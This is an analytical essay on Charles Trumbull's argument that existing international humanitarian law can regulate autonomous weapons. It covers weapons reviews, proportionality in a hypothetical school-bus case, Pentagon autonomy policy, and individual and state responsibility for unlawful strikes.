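# Charles Trumbull on how the existing law of armed conflict can regulate autonomous weapons

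## Who Charles Trumbull is and what he set out to show

Charles P. Trumbull IV is an American lawyer who spent most of his career at the US State Department and now teaches at the University of South Carolina. In *Autonomous Weapons* (2020), an article for the Emory International Law Review, he asked whether weapons that find and attack targets on their own need new international law, a question governments had been discussing in Geneva since 2014. Trumbull argued that existing law can regulate these weapons, and that its duties fall on people, who cannot pass them to a machine.

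In most of this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, distinguishes it in *What is international humanitarian law?* from the UN Charter's rules on whether a state may go to war. An invading army and a defending one therefore have the same duties under IHL.

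### A government lawyer in the Geneva talks

Trumbull worked in the Office of the Legal Adviser, the State Department's law office, from 2008 to 2013 and again from 2016 to 2024. According to his University of South Carolina CV, his work there on political-military affairs included handling law-of-war questions and serving on the US delegation to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum where states discuss autonomous weapons. He moved to the US mission in Geneva in 2020 and served as deputy head of the delegation while there. He left for the university in 2024. In 2025 he advised Ukraine's defence ministry on its policies for autonomous weapons and for weapons reviews, the legal checks a state runs on a new weapon.

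The CCW is a 1980 treaty, in force since 1983. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) describes it as an umbrella, a general text with five protocols under it, to which members can add more. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a decision. Human Rights Watch published a report against autonomous weapons in 2012, and the UN human rights expert Christof Heyns followed with his own. In Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the UN's disarmament chief at the time recalls pressing governments to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where sixteen countries backed taking it to the CCW. In 2013 the treaty's members told their chair to call an informal meeting of experts. Three years of such meetings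 led to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has run the talks since 2017, as Bruun records in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. The calendar of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed two more weeks of sessions for the group in 2026.

When Trumbull's article appeared, the group was, in his words, "deeply divided". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) counted about two dozen countries that wanted a pre-emptive ban, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico. Germany and France preferred a political declaration without legal force. Most major military powers, including the United States, opposed new international rules.

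Trumbull had served on the American delegation, and the argument he published suited the American position. The Regulatory Review's summary of the article, *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, notes that he wrote in a personal capacity. This matters legally because part of IHL is custom, which grows out of what states do and what they accept as law. A US delegate's statement in Geneva is evidence of what the United States accepts, but an article by the same person is not, and no other government can hold the United States to it. The State Department gave its own view in an April 2020 paper, *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, which treats the campaigners' case against "killer robots" as simple only at first glance.

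The overlap with US policy is a reason to read Trumbull closely, but hardly to dismiss him. Because he was writing for himself, he could admit difficulties that a delegate might prefer to leave out, and he admits many. He has also moved somewhat from the government's position. In *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), which he wrote after leaving government, he urged the United States to help shape a limited treaty.

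### The rules he relies on

Most of Trumbull's argument rests on the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to it, but ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) describes all three duties as customary, which makes them binding on every side in every armed conflict. In a post for Articles of War, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Trumbull accepts that distinction and proportionality are customary.

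Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a bridge is a civilian object except when, for instance, the enemy is moving troops across it.

The rule of proportionality bans an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. If a power station supplies both an army barracks and a hospital, it may well be a military objective, but the commander still has to judge, without a formula, whether the harm from cutting the hospital's power would be excessive compared with the advantage of cutting power to the barracks.

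Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify targets and limit civilian harm. They include warning civilians where possible and calling off an attack that has become unlawful. For example, if a pilot on the way to bomb an ammunition depot sees that a street market has opened beside it, the pilot must reconsider the attack, even though it was lawful when the mission began.

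All these duties depend on facts that change, sometimes within minutes, and on what the attacker knew, or reasonably should have known, at the time. Trumbull stresses in his 2025 post that IHL does not impose strict liability for every civilian death. A commander who made a reasonable decision in good faith on incomplete information has not broken the law merely because the strike went badly. Trumbull's argument about autonomous weapons relies heavily on this principle. If legality depends on the decision rather than the outcome, then a killing by a machine should be assessed by examining the human decision behind it.

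### From sentry guns to weapons that judge for themselves

How far back that decision lies depends on the weapon. Trumbull treats autonomy as one or more spectrums and places weapons along them according to what they can do without a person.

On Trumbull's account, semi-autonomous weapons can find targets, track them and steer towards them, but they can attack only those a human operator has selected. His example is the SGR A-1, a South Korean sentry system on the border with North Korea. Its sensors locate and follow a possible intruder, and then a person has to decide whether to fire. Some homing munitions also count as semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers them at the end of their flight, because they chase a target someone has already chosen.

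The Israeli Harpy is an autonomous weapon. *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) describes it as a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. Its operators choose enemy radars as the target in advance, but they need not know which radar the drone will find, or when. The drone matches a signal to a type of object that humans have already judged to be a lawful target. The Regulatory Review reports that Trumbull also looks ahead to "fully autonomous weapons", which would take over more of the decision, for example by assessing for themselves what is a military objective.

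Others use "fully autonomous" for different points on the spectrum. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, in the Yale Law Journal, applies the term to any weapon that can fire without human input once activated, which would include the Harpy. Trumbull reports that France reserves it for a weapon that can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework. Two governments could therefore both promise to ban fully autonomous weapons, with one meaning a drone already in service and the other a machine that nobody has built.

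This is part of why Trumbull doubts that a clear line separates autonomous weapons from others. He avoids "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the official term in Geneva, because he thinks it is confusing and politically loaded and implies that such a line exists. He also doubts the line because autonomy varies in kind as well as in degree. He borrows from Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomy in warfare, the idea that autonomy has separate dimensions: the relationship between human and machine, the task the machine performs, and the sophistication of its decision-making. A missile might navigate by itself but leave every choice of target to a person. Another weapon might need a pilot for most of its flight and then pick its own target in the last seconds. A lawyer would learn very little from ranking one as more autonomous than the other. By 2024 Trumbull was writing more bluntly that autonomy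 is a capability, not a class of weapon, and that the real worries are the quality of the technology and how armed forces use it.

Trumbull is surely right that the usual definition is broad. It covers anti-missile defences as well as the Harpy, and few people want to outlaw a system that shoots down incoming missiles. A ban on everything it covers would therefore include weapons that cause little concern. The definition can still be useful, though, because the law often draws lines across continuous quantities, such as speed, without any deep difference between the two sides. Most states and the ICRC use the broad definition, and Trumbull adopts it himself in his 2024 essay. Someone who wants new rules can answer his objection by regulating all the weapons the definition covers and prohibiting only some of them.

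### The thesis and its limits

IHL contains no rule against autonomy as such. It does ban weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or cannot discriminate between lawful and unlawful targets, but according to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull argues that an autonomous weapon need not do either. These bans depend more on a weapon's design than on its effects in a particular strike. IHL also regulates how people use weapons, and Trumbull's point here is that it gives legal duties to people and none to the drone. A commander who once ordered soldiers to fire, and who now releases a drone that picks its own moment, has still decided to use force, and IHL applies to that decision. So if a machine makes a choice that a soldier used to make, responsibility shifts from the soldier to the people who develop and deploy the weapon.

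Trumbull's premise is much less controversial than his conclusion. In its 2026 guidance, the ICRC writes, in nearly his terms, that legal assessments of an attack "cannot be outsourced to machines". Commanders may use software to calculate a blast radius, for instance, but they must treat the result as information and make the legal judgment themselves. Yet the ICRC and a majority of states want new rules. As Trumbull reports their view, people may be unable to predict or explain what an autonomous weapon will do well enough to make the assessments IHL requires. Both sides agree that the commander has the legal duties. They disagree over whether the commander can carry them out, and saying that the duties cannot be delegated does not settle that question.

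Trumbull's reference to developers is also harder to defend than his reference to commanders. The precautions that the ICRC lists apply to those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. An engineer who finished the targeting software years before the war is not obviously any of these, so Trumbull needs a further argument to show that the law applies to that engineer.

The title of Trumbull's article says that existing law *can* regulate future weapons. In the abstract, he presents the article as an account of how international humanitarian law (IHL) "can and should be interpreted" as warfare changes. He concedes that technology is rapidly outpacing what he calls the "more glacial evolution of IHL", and that machine learning will strain current readings of the rules. He argues that states can respond by interpreting the law they have and, on The Regulatory Review's account, by developing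 non-binding good practices alongside it. This is more modest than claiming that the rules, exactly as states now read them, could be applied to any future weapon. It is also harder to refute, because a critic has to show that interpretation will fail, not just that it hasn't happened yet.

Trumbull also does not ask whether future weapons could make the judgments that IHL requires of humans, a question he regards as technical and speculative. Many critics start with that question. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes their core objection as being that computer systems lack the human-level judgment needed to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. For a weapon like the Harpy, Trumbull can reasonably treat this lack of judgment as a property of the tool, like the accuracy of a shell, that the commander must take into account before using it. The question is harder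 to set aside for the fully autonomous weapons at the far end of his spectrum. If the weapon decides what counts as a military objective, either the commander has somehow made that judgment beforehand for everything the weapon might choose to attack, or the commander has delegated it, which on Trumbull's premise the law does not allow.

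## Approving a weapon and deciding to launch it

People make two legal decisions about a weapon like the Harpy before it attacks anything. Government lawyers decide whether their armed forces may have the weapon, often years before a war, and a commander later decides whether to launch it in a particular place on a particular day. Trumbull's argument depends on the law working for both decisions, and autonomy causes different problems for each.

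### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains what this involves for weapons that use AI. Reviewers check the weapon's normal or expected use against every rule that binds the state, but need not consider every way someone might misuse it. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires it to. The treaty has more than 170 parties, yet Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. Countries that do review weapons tend to keep the results secret.

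No treaty names autonomous weapons, so a reviewer has to apply two general bans. Trumbull argues that an autonomous weapon need not breach either. The ban on unnecessary suffering concerns how a weapon injures people. A drone with an ordinary explosive warhead causes the same wounds whether a pilot or a computer chose the target, so its autonomy does not breach this rule. The ban on indiscriminate weapons is harder to satisfy, because it covers any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The Harpy seems to pass, because its operators direct it at radars.

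Wood (2025) defends a position similar to Trumbull's against critics who think autonomous weapons are indiscriminate no matter how wisely commanders choose when to use them. Wood argues that the principle of distinction regulates uses of weapons more than weapons themselves. For instance, a soldier can murder a civilian with a very accurate rifle, and can lawfully fire a crude mortar at an enemy camp in an empty valley. Wood finds an early version of the argument in law professor Michael Schmitt's 2012 reply to Human Rights Watch, and notes that critics such as Heyns for a time carefully separated a system from its deployments.

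Unpredictability remains a legal problem despite Wood's point. The legal definition of an indiscriminate attack includes the use of a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that it is difficult to see how anyone could adequately direct a seriously unreliable one. A commander could not correct that defect by taking more care. But only a very unpredictable weapon would fail everywhere. A weapon that confuses lorries with tanks in a city may be dependable on a desert front where the only vehicles are tanks, and a reviewer who discovers this can restrict its use to the desert.

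### Weapons that change after approval

The value of such a restriction depends on the quality of the tests behind it. According to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull accepts that reviews depend on reliability and predictability, meaning that the weapon consistently does what its makers expect. A weapon that learns from its surroundings may behave differently in the field than in testing, including in ways no human predicted. He holds that this does not make autonomous weapons unlawful, and he favors voluntary good practice over a universal testing standard as a way to make them more reliable.

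A critic could argue that the lawyers' approval is worthless if the weapon that goes to war is no longer the one they examined. Buchan, who is not writing against Trumbull, gives several reasons that support this objection. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a weapon that told soldiers from civilians in every test may have done so by luck. If its training data was incomplete, biased or synthetic, it may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. An enemy may interfere with it, for example by altering the look of a school bus until the system mistakes it for a military transport. A system that keeps learning can also develop what engineers call emergent behaviour, which no earlier test could have covered.

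Only one of these problems, emergent behaviour, requires the weapon to change after approval. Trumbull's 2025 post for Articles of War likewise treats learning during a mission as an additional source of uncertainty. An armed force can avoid this uncertainty by updating the software only between missions, when someone can test the new version. The objection is therefore much stronger against weapons that alter their own behaviour during an operation than against weapons whose makers used machine learning only in development.

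Lawyers disagree about when to repeat the review for weapons that change. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, including while they are in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Trimming a drone's weight to save fuel would not count, but modifying defensive software so that it pursues an enemy on the enemy's own networks would. This test works well when engineers make the change, because they know they have made it. But a weapon that learns in the field could change materially without anyone intending it, and someone would have to be monitoring it to notice. Buchan's account of emergent behaviour therefore seems to require continuous monitoring, even if it does not require continuous legal review. Battlefield commanders could not easily take over this job. Buchan allows that they may conduct reviews with their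 legal advisers, but doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to review complex AI.

Buchan more helpfully describes a review as a "dyadic process", in which reviewers also inform the commanders who will use the weapon. The article's example is an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can then give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it. If the technical experts cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer may have to set strict conditions, such as defensive use only or direct human control throughout. If even those would not be enough, the reviewer may have to keep the weapon off the battlefield.

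This answers much of the objection, because reviewers can state the limits within which their evidence holds even though they cannot certify how a learning system will behave in future. A commander who ignored those limits would find it hard to argue that they had acted reasonably. The checklist fails only if the weapon's behaviour changes within the limits, because commanders would then be relying on a description of an earlier version.

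### Judging the decision to attack

The test under IHL is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. More than one decision may be lawful in the same situation. Buchan borrows an example from the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein. A soldier who hears rustling and fires blindly into a dense wood has probably made an indiscriminate attack. The same shot would probably not be indiscriminate if she were crossing enemy territory and had intelligence reports of an ambush planned from that wood.

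Trumbull thinks autonomous weapons make this standard harder to apply. Reasonableness depends on a comparison with what other commanders would have done, and there is little to compare until armed forces have more experience with these weapons. The relevant information is also scattered, which he calls a "distributed knowledge problem". According to The Regulatory Review's summary, the commander depends on programmers, testers, intelligence units, satellite imagery, weather forecasters and the weapon's own sensors. This makes it harder to assign blame after a mistaken strike. It can also affect the decision to launch, because if testers found a serious flaw and nobody passed it on, a commander might reasonably decide to use a weapon that should not have been used. Buchan's kind of review would help, since commanders who have received the test results cannot say they didn't know about them.

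Trumbull's post for Articles of War is more specific about what the commander does not know, including whether the weapon will identify its target correctly. This uncertainty matters mainly for distinction, because Additional Protocol I forbids attacks when there is doubt about whether a person or object is a lawful target. It also matters for precautions, which include the duty to verify targets.

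The other unknown is when and where the weapon will strike. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds something to attack, may strike days after launch and miles away. This matters little for distinction if the target is a tank, but a mobile-phone mast that was a lawful target at launch may be a civilian object by the time of the strike if the enemy has stopped using it.

Trumbull considers proportionality the harder problem. He imagines a weapon that searches for tanks for 24 hours over 100 square miles. Civilians are unlikely to be near a tank in an open field where armies are fighting, but attacking one as it drives through a town could do much more harm. If nobody is monitoring the weapon, nobody can take the precaution of calling off the attack. For this reason, the Red Cross proposes legal limits on how long and over how large an area such weapons may be used.

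Trumbull replies that soldiers have never had certainty, since circumstances can also change between the launch of a long-range missile and its impact. The comparison addresses uncertainty about time better than uncertainty about place. Someone who fires a missile at a bridge knows the target and can find out who lives beside it, but a commander who releases a drone over 100 square miles of fields and towns has to judge the harm at every place where a tank might turn up. Trumbull thinks the lawfulness of the attack depends on the weapon's capabilities, how the operator uses it and the surroundings. A more cautious rule, which he does not adopt, would allow a launch only if a strike would be proportionate even at the worst place a tank might appear.

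### The drone and the school bus

To show how these factors interact, Trumbull imagines a drone that loiters over a chosen area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In tests, the drone recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull concedes that this error rate looks unacceptable at first, given the relatively modest advantage of destroying one vehicle.

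The size of the risk depends on how many armoured vehicles and buses are in the area, which neither percentage includes. The arithmetic below applies Trumbull's two rates to numbers invented for this report, and assumes that the commander has enough drones to strike everything the drones identify as a target.

| Armoured vehicles detected | School buses detected | Expected strikes on armoured vehicles | Expected strikes on buses | Share of strikes that hit a bus |
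|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 19.8 | 0.5 | about 1 in 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.98 | 10 | about 5 in 6 |

When there are about ten buses for every armoured vehicle, a strike is as likely to hit a bus as an armoured vehicle. The drone is the same whatever the mix of traffic, so a reviewer who knew only the test results could not say whether launching it would be lawful. The commander can find out roughly what is on the roads but needs both error rates from the reviewer, because "99% accurate" alone would be badly misleading. The example supports Wood's view that the law has to take into account how people use a weapon.

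IHL sets no acceptable error rate, but if five strikes in six would hit buses, no reasonable commander could treat the drone's identification as verifying a target. An error rate of one in forty is more arguable, though the risk is still not small. At that rate, if every bus carried 40 children, an average of about one child per strike would be aboard a struck bus.

Trumbull discusses the danger to those children under proportionality, as collateral damage. This fits slightly awkwardly, because proportionality weighs the incidental harm from attacking a military objective, and here the drone dives at the bus itself. His approach makes sense if the "attack" is the commander's decision to launch against armoured vehicles, with the chance of hitting a bus among the expected side effects. If each dive is a separate attack, then a dive at a bus is an attack on a civilian object, and the main question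 is whether the commander did everything feasible to verify the target.

Trumbull proposes that the operator narrow the mission. At night a bus will probably have no children on it. Most buses are then parked at schools, so the operator should be able to protect them by locating the schools in the area and programming the drone to stay 500 feet away. In a town, a smaller munition would reduce the harm to people near a real armoured vehicle. For Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected militants to their homes, Buchan similarly recommends waiting until fewer civilians are at risk or choosing less destructive munitions. Trumbull writes in Articles of War that after taking these measures, operators can be confident that the drone will not strike civilian objects or cause excessive harm, even if they don't know when or where it will attack.

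That is too confident. An empty school bus is still a civilian object, and flying at night does not help the drone tell a bus from an armoured vehicle. A smaller munition does not save a bus that the drone has mistaken for its target. Distinction therefore depends almost entirely on the exclusion zones, which protect only the buses that are where the operator expects them to be. In a war, schools close, drivers take buses home, and local authorities use buses to evacuate civilians, sometimes at night. If the zones protected 95 of the 100 buses in the table's second row, leaving 5 buses and 2 armoured vehicles, about 1 strike in 5 would still hit a bus.

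The remedies also address only an error that testers happened to find. If operators do not know that the drone mistakes certain objects for armour, they cannot draw zones around them. Where a radio link is available, a person could also look at the drone's picture before it dives, a precaution that Trumbull does not list. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target may well require this. But armed forces want autonomy partly for places where communications are poor, and there the operator's last chance to intervene may come before launch.

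### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Trumbull's remedies work only if engineers have built the drone so that operators can adjust its area, timing and munition. He cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, as the reason American engineers must do so. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023 with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

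This cannot mean that a person must approve every strike, since that would rule out autonomous weapons as most people define them. For Trumbull's drone, human judgment mostly means choosing the time, place and munition based on the test results. What counts as "appropriate" presumably varies with the weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may need little more than a decision to switch it on, while the drone needs much closer attention over a town. The word is flexible enough for one policy to cover both, but an official could also approve a weapon with very little human involvement and call that appropriate. Other parts of the directive are more concrete. According to the summary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, the directive requires testing and requires that humans be able to intervene if a weapon begins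 to operate in unintended ways.

The directive is policy, so the US government can rewrite it without any other state's agreement. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the aim was to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by the start of December.

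The order alarmed Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) credited the 2023 version with ensuring that weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow for termination. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Trumbull's answer to the school-bus problem relies on that testing and on those geographical limits. If a future drone lacked them, IHL would still fully bind the commander, who would have fewer ways to comply and in some places could not lawfully launch the drone.

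## Assigning responsibility for an unlawful strike

When an attack breaks IHL, a court may convict an individual of a war crime, which requires proof of what that person did and of their state of mind. The state whose forces made the attack may also be responsible; it then owes reparation, but nobody is imprisoned for it. The alleged accountability gap is that nobody can be held responsible for unlawful harm done by an autonomous weapon. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, McDougall (2019) reports that some experts expect such a gap, others deny it, and some do not see it as a problem.

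### How the gap could arise

In *Making the Case* (2016), published four years before Trumbull's article, Human Rights Watch argued that weapons that attack without meaningful human control over each strike create a responsibility gap. A court cannot convict the weapon, because a crime requires a mental state and a machine has none. The commander did not order the particular attack on civilians, so Human Rights Watch thinks the commander is directly responsible only if they launched the weapon to commit a crime. A programmer is not criminally responsible for an attack that they neither intended nor could foresee.

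That leaves command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch thinks this doctrine suits machines poorly, because a robot without a mental state commits no crime for the commander to prevent. The commander may also not understand the technology well enough to foresee the attack, or may have lost the radio link needed to stop it. Victims could bring civil suits, but these are expensive, and US law presumptively protects the government and contractors who build weapons to its specifications. A no-fault fund could compensate victims, but Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would create one and adds that compensation does not assign blame.

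Much of this argument depends on Human Rights Watch's claim, made when discussing proportionality, that deciding to deploy a fully autonomous weapon is not equivalent to deciding to attack. Trumbull disagrees. If launching the drone is itself a decision to use force, the commander's own conduct can be the crime, whether or not a machine can commit one. The prosecutor then doesn't need to rely on command responsibility, because the drone is the commander's weapon and not a subordinate.

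### Trumbull's answer for individuals

A commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians commits a war crime, just as if they had used a rifle. Human Rights Watch accepts this, and also that someone who designs a weapon specifically to commit crimes could be guilty. Trumbull argues more broadly that responsibility shifts to developers and deployers. But according to The Regulatory Review, he admits that war crimes are harder to assess when nobody clearly intended the harm, which he expects to be usual with autonomous weapons.

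Responsibility is hard to assign partly because of the distributed knowledge problem. Suppose a tester knows that a drone mistakes some buses for armoured vehicles, and an intelligence officer knows that evacuation buses will use a certain road tonight. Anyone who knew both facts would see the danger, but if the commander knows neither, no single person foresaw the strike, even though the armed forces as a whole had the information to foresee it. Criminal law judges each person by what that person knew, so a court cannot add the officer's knowledge to the tester's. Helping to cause the strike is not enough for guilt. As Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, criminal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness.

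Trumbull proposes recklessness as the test for these cases. A commander intends to hit a school bus if that is the aim of the attack. A reckless commander realises there is a serious and unjustified risk of hitting one and launches anyway. A negligent commander does not recognise the risk, though a reasonable commander would. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) quotes the Red Cross's commentary on the Additional Protocols, which describes a reckless person as one who "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening".

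Lawyers disagree about whether this is already the law. Crootof writes that war crimes require wilful conduct, which can include recklessness for some violations. But Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, wrote in 2025 that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent, citing a 2008 decision of the International Criminal Court. Courts might therefore disagree about whether meeting Trumbull's test is enough to convict.

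Recklessness also needs a clearer definition, because almost every attack carries some risk to civilians and armed forces have little experience of which risks are acceptable with these weapons. Trumbull recommends that states develop norms of professional behaviour and national rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how a country's military may use force. The rules might require a commander to read the test results and to limit how long and how far the drone may search. A commander who knowingly ignored those rules could hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger. In *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Winter (2026) lists conditions for human oversight that could serve as such rules, including operators who can anticipate the weapon's effects, fixed mission parameters, a means of deactivation and a clearly defined area.

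Better records would make it easier to prove what people knew. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a paper from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department centre in Hawaii, argues that AI systems can log the information considered and the options rejected, often more objectively than people remember them.

A weakness of Trumbull's proposal is that armed forces would write these norms for themselves. If one country's rules were lax, its commanders could lawfully take risks that would count as reckless elsewhere. Breaking a rule is also better evidence of negligence than of recklessness, since a commander who never read the manual may have been unaware of the danger.

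### Three versions of the school-bus strike

Trumbull's hypothetical drone, which mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, illustrates the scope of his test. Suppose the drone destroys a bus full of children.

In one version, the commander had read the error rate and launched the drone over a town as schools were letting out, without programming it to avoid them. The commander was reckless and so is guilty under Trumbull's standard, even if they hoped the drone would find only armour. A court that required direct intent might acquit. Knowing the error rate would not always make a commander reckless, though. Someone who launched the same drone over a front line where buses almost never go would be accepting a far smaller risk, and perhaps a reasonable one.

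In another version, the testers knew about the error but nobody told the commander. The commander was not reckless, though they may have been negligent if professional norms required them to ask for the results. A tester who deliberately hid the results, knowing that the drone would fly near buses, might well have been reckless. But the prosecutor would also have to show that the tester committed or contributed to the crime, perhaps years before the strike. Bo treats the conditions for convicting programmers and weapons reviewers as an open question. If the test report merely went to the wrong office, everyone involved may have been at most negligent, in which case nobody committed a crime under Trumbull's standard. His claim that responsibility shifts to developers is weakest here, because the commander is no longer to blame and the law may not hold anyone else responsible.

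Finally, if the tests were thorough and the drone failed because of a combination of dust, light and paint that nobody could have anticipated, no individual is criminally liable. Crootof thinks that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and argues that nobody should be criminally liable in such cases. That seems right as a matter of criminal justice, but it leaves the children's families with nobody to hold responsible.

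### What the state answers for

Trumbull suggests that emphasising state responsibility over individual responsibility could help prevent an accountability gap. The rules on state responsibility come mainly from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains how they apply to military AI. A state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The state of mind of the people involved matters only if it is part of the rule they broke. A commander is an organ of the state, so the commander's conduct counts as the state's even if they disobeyed instructions.

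The state is therefore responsible along with the reckless commander, and a claimant need not wait for a criminal conviction. State responsibility could help most when the testers knew of the risk and the commander did not. If they all worked for the same armed forces, the state could hardly excuse itself by saying that one office had failed to inform another. But Pacholska argues that the breach depends on whether the commander did what was feasible to verify the target. On that view, a commander who reasonably trusted the drone may not have broken the rule, and the claimant would have to challenge the weapons review instead. Pacholska accepts that an overlooked design failure can sometimes make a state responsible under Article 36, but that article does not bind the United States.

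In *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published by West Point's Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako argues that it is difficult to attribute a weapon's unpredictable acts to a state when no human specifically directed them. Mako criticises the general position without naming Trumbull. Pacholska has a convincing reply. The wrongful act is the commander's decision to use the weapon, so a claimant can attribute that decision to the state without attributing anything to the machine. It is harder to show that the decision was wrongful.

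### When the mistake was reasonable

Pacholska imagines a military base defended by a gun system that can detect approaching people. One night, villagers fleeing enemy fighters run towards the base, carrying machetes for protection, and do not heed its warnings. In one version, the system flags them as a threat, human sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the system fires without separate confirmation.

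Pacholska finds a breach when the system fires on its own, because the commander did not do everything feasible to verify the target. If the sentries confirm the threat and no other precaution was feasible, she thinks it is defensible to say that nobody broke the law, because the commander made an honest and reasonable mistake. Without a breach, the state is not legally responsible, even though its forces killed civilians.

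The law is unsettled on whether a breach of the duty of distinction depends on the attacker's state of mind. Some scholars argue that it does not, because the treaty requires wilfulness for the corresponding grave breach but not for the basic rule. Pacholska finds modest support for the opposite view. In 2005 the commission that heard claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia looked for deliberate targeting or indiscriminate attacks, and did not treat destroyed civilian property as proof of unlawful attacks. Official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States also make the attacker's intent or honest belief relevant.

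If Pacholska is right, the state probably owes no reparation for the bus strike that nobody could have foreseen, though it might pay the families anyway, as some states do without admitting responsibility. Her view supports Trumbull's claim that autonomy does not create the gap in responsibility, since the same gap exists when human sentries make the mistake. But it also means that state responsibility cannot close the gap. A claim against the state can succeed even when no guilty individual can be identified, but it may fail if everyone acted reasonably.

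The Regulatory Review describes Trumbull's recklessness test as a requirement for IHL violations, not only for war crimes. Read literally, this means a state would also escape responsibility for merely negligent attacks, which would make the responsibility gap much wider. The test makes more sense as a limit on criminal punishment.

The excuse that nobody could have known should also weaken with experience. After the drone has hit one bus, a commander who launches it again in similar conditions without investigating the strike can no longer call the danger unforeseeable. But armed forces may not learn from such incidents. Pacholska cites UN experts who in 2021 criticised the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, whose investigators often blamed civilian deaths on "technical error", for not appearing to change its procedures in response.

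Pacholska proposes a change for fully autonomous weapons, which she defines as the French do. She would treat such a weapon as an agent of the state, much like a state organ, so that its conduct counted directly as the state's. If a weapon passed its review and malfunctioned when a commander used it in the conditions for which it was tested, she thinks it would be unfair to make the state's responsibility depend on finding fault with that commander. She relies on a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice that broadly defined an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom the UN acts. She would extend this idea to objects, and acknowledges that nobody has yet used it this way.

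The proposal would not make the weapon responsible, so it is compatible with Trumbull's premise that legal duties fall on humans and states. But it solves only the problem of attribution. If an honest mistake by a soldier is not a breach, a court would still have to decide what counts as an honest mistake by a machine. Pacholska leaves the details of applying the rules for state organs to further research. A rule like the one that makes a launching state liable for damage its space objects cause would be more useful to the families.

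### Mistakes as a fault in the system

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that human warfare already has an accountability gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if the vehicle is full of civilians. Heller therefore thinks a gap for autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the existing one. He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

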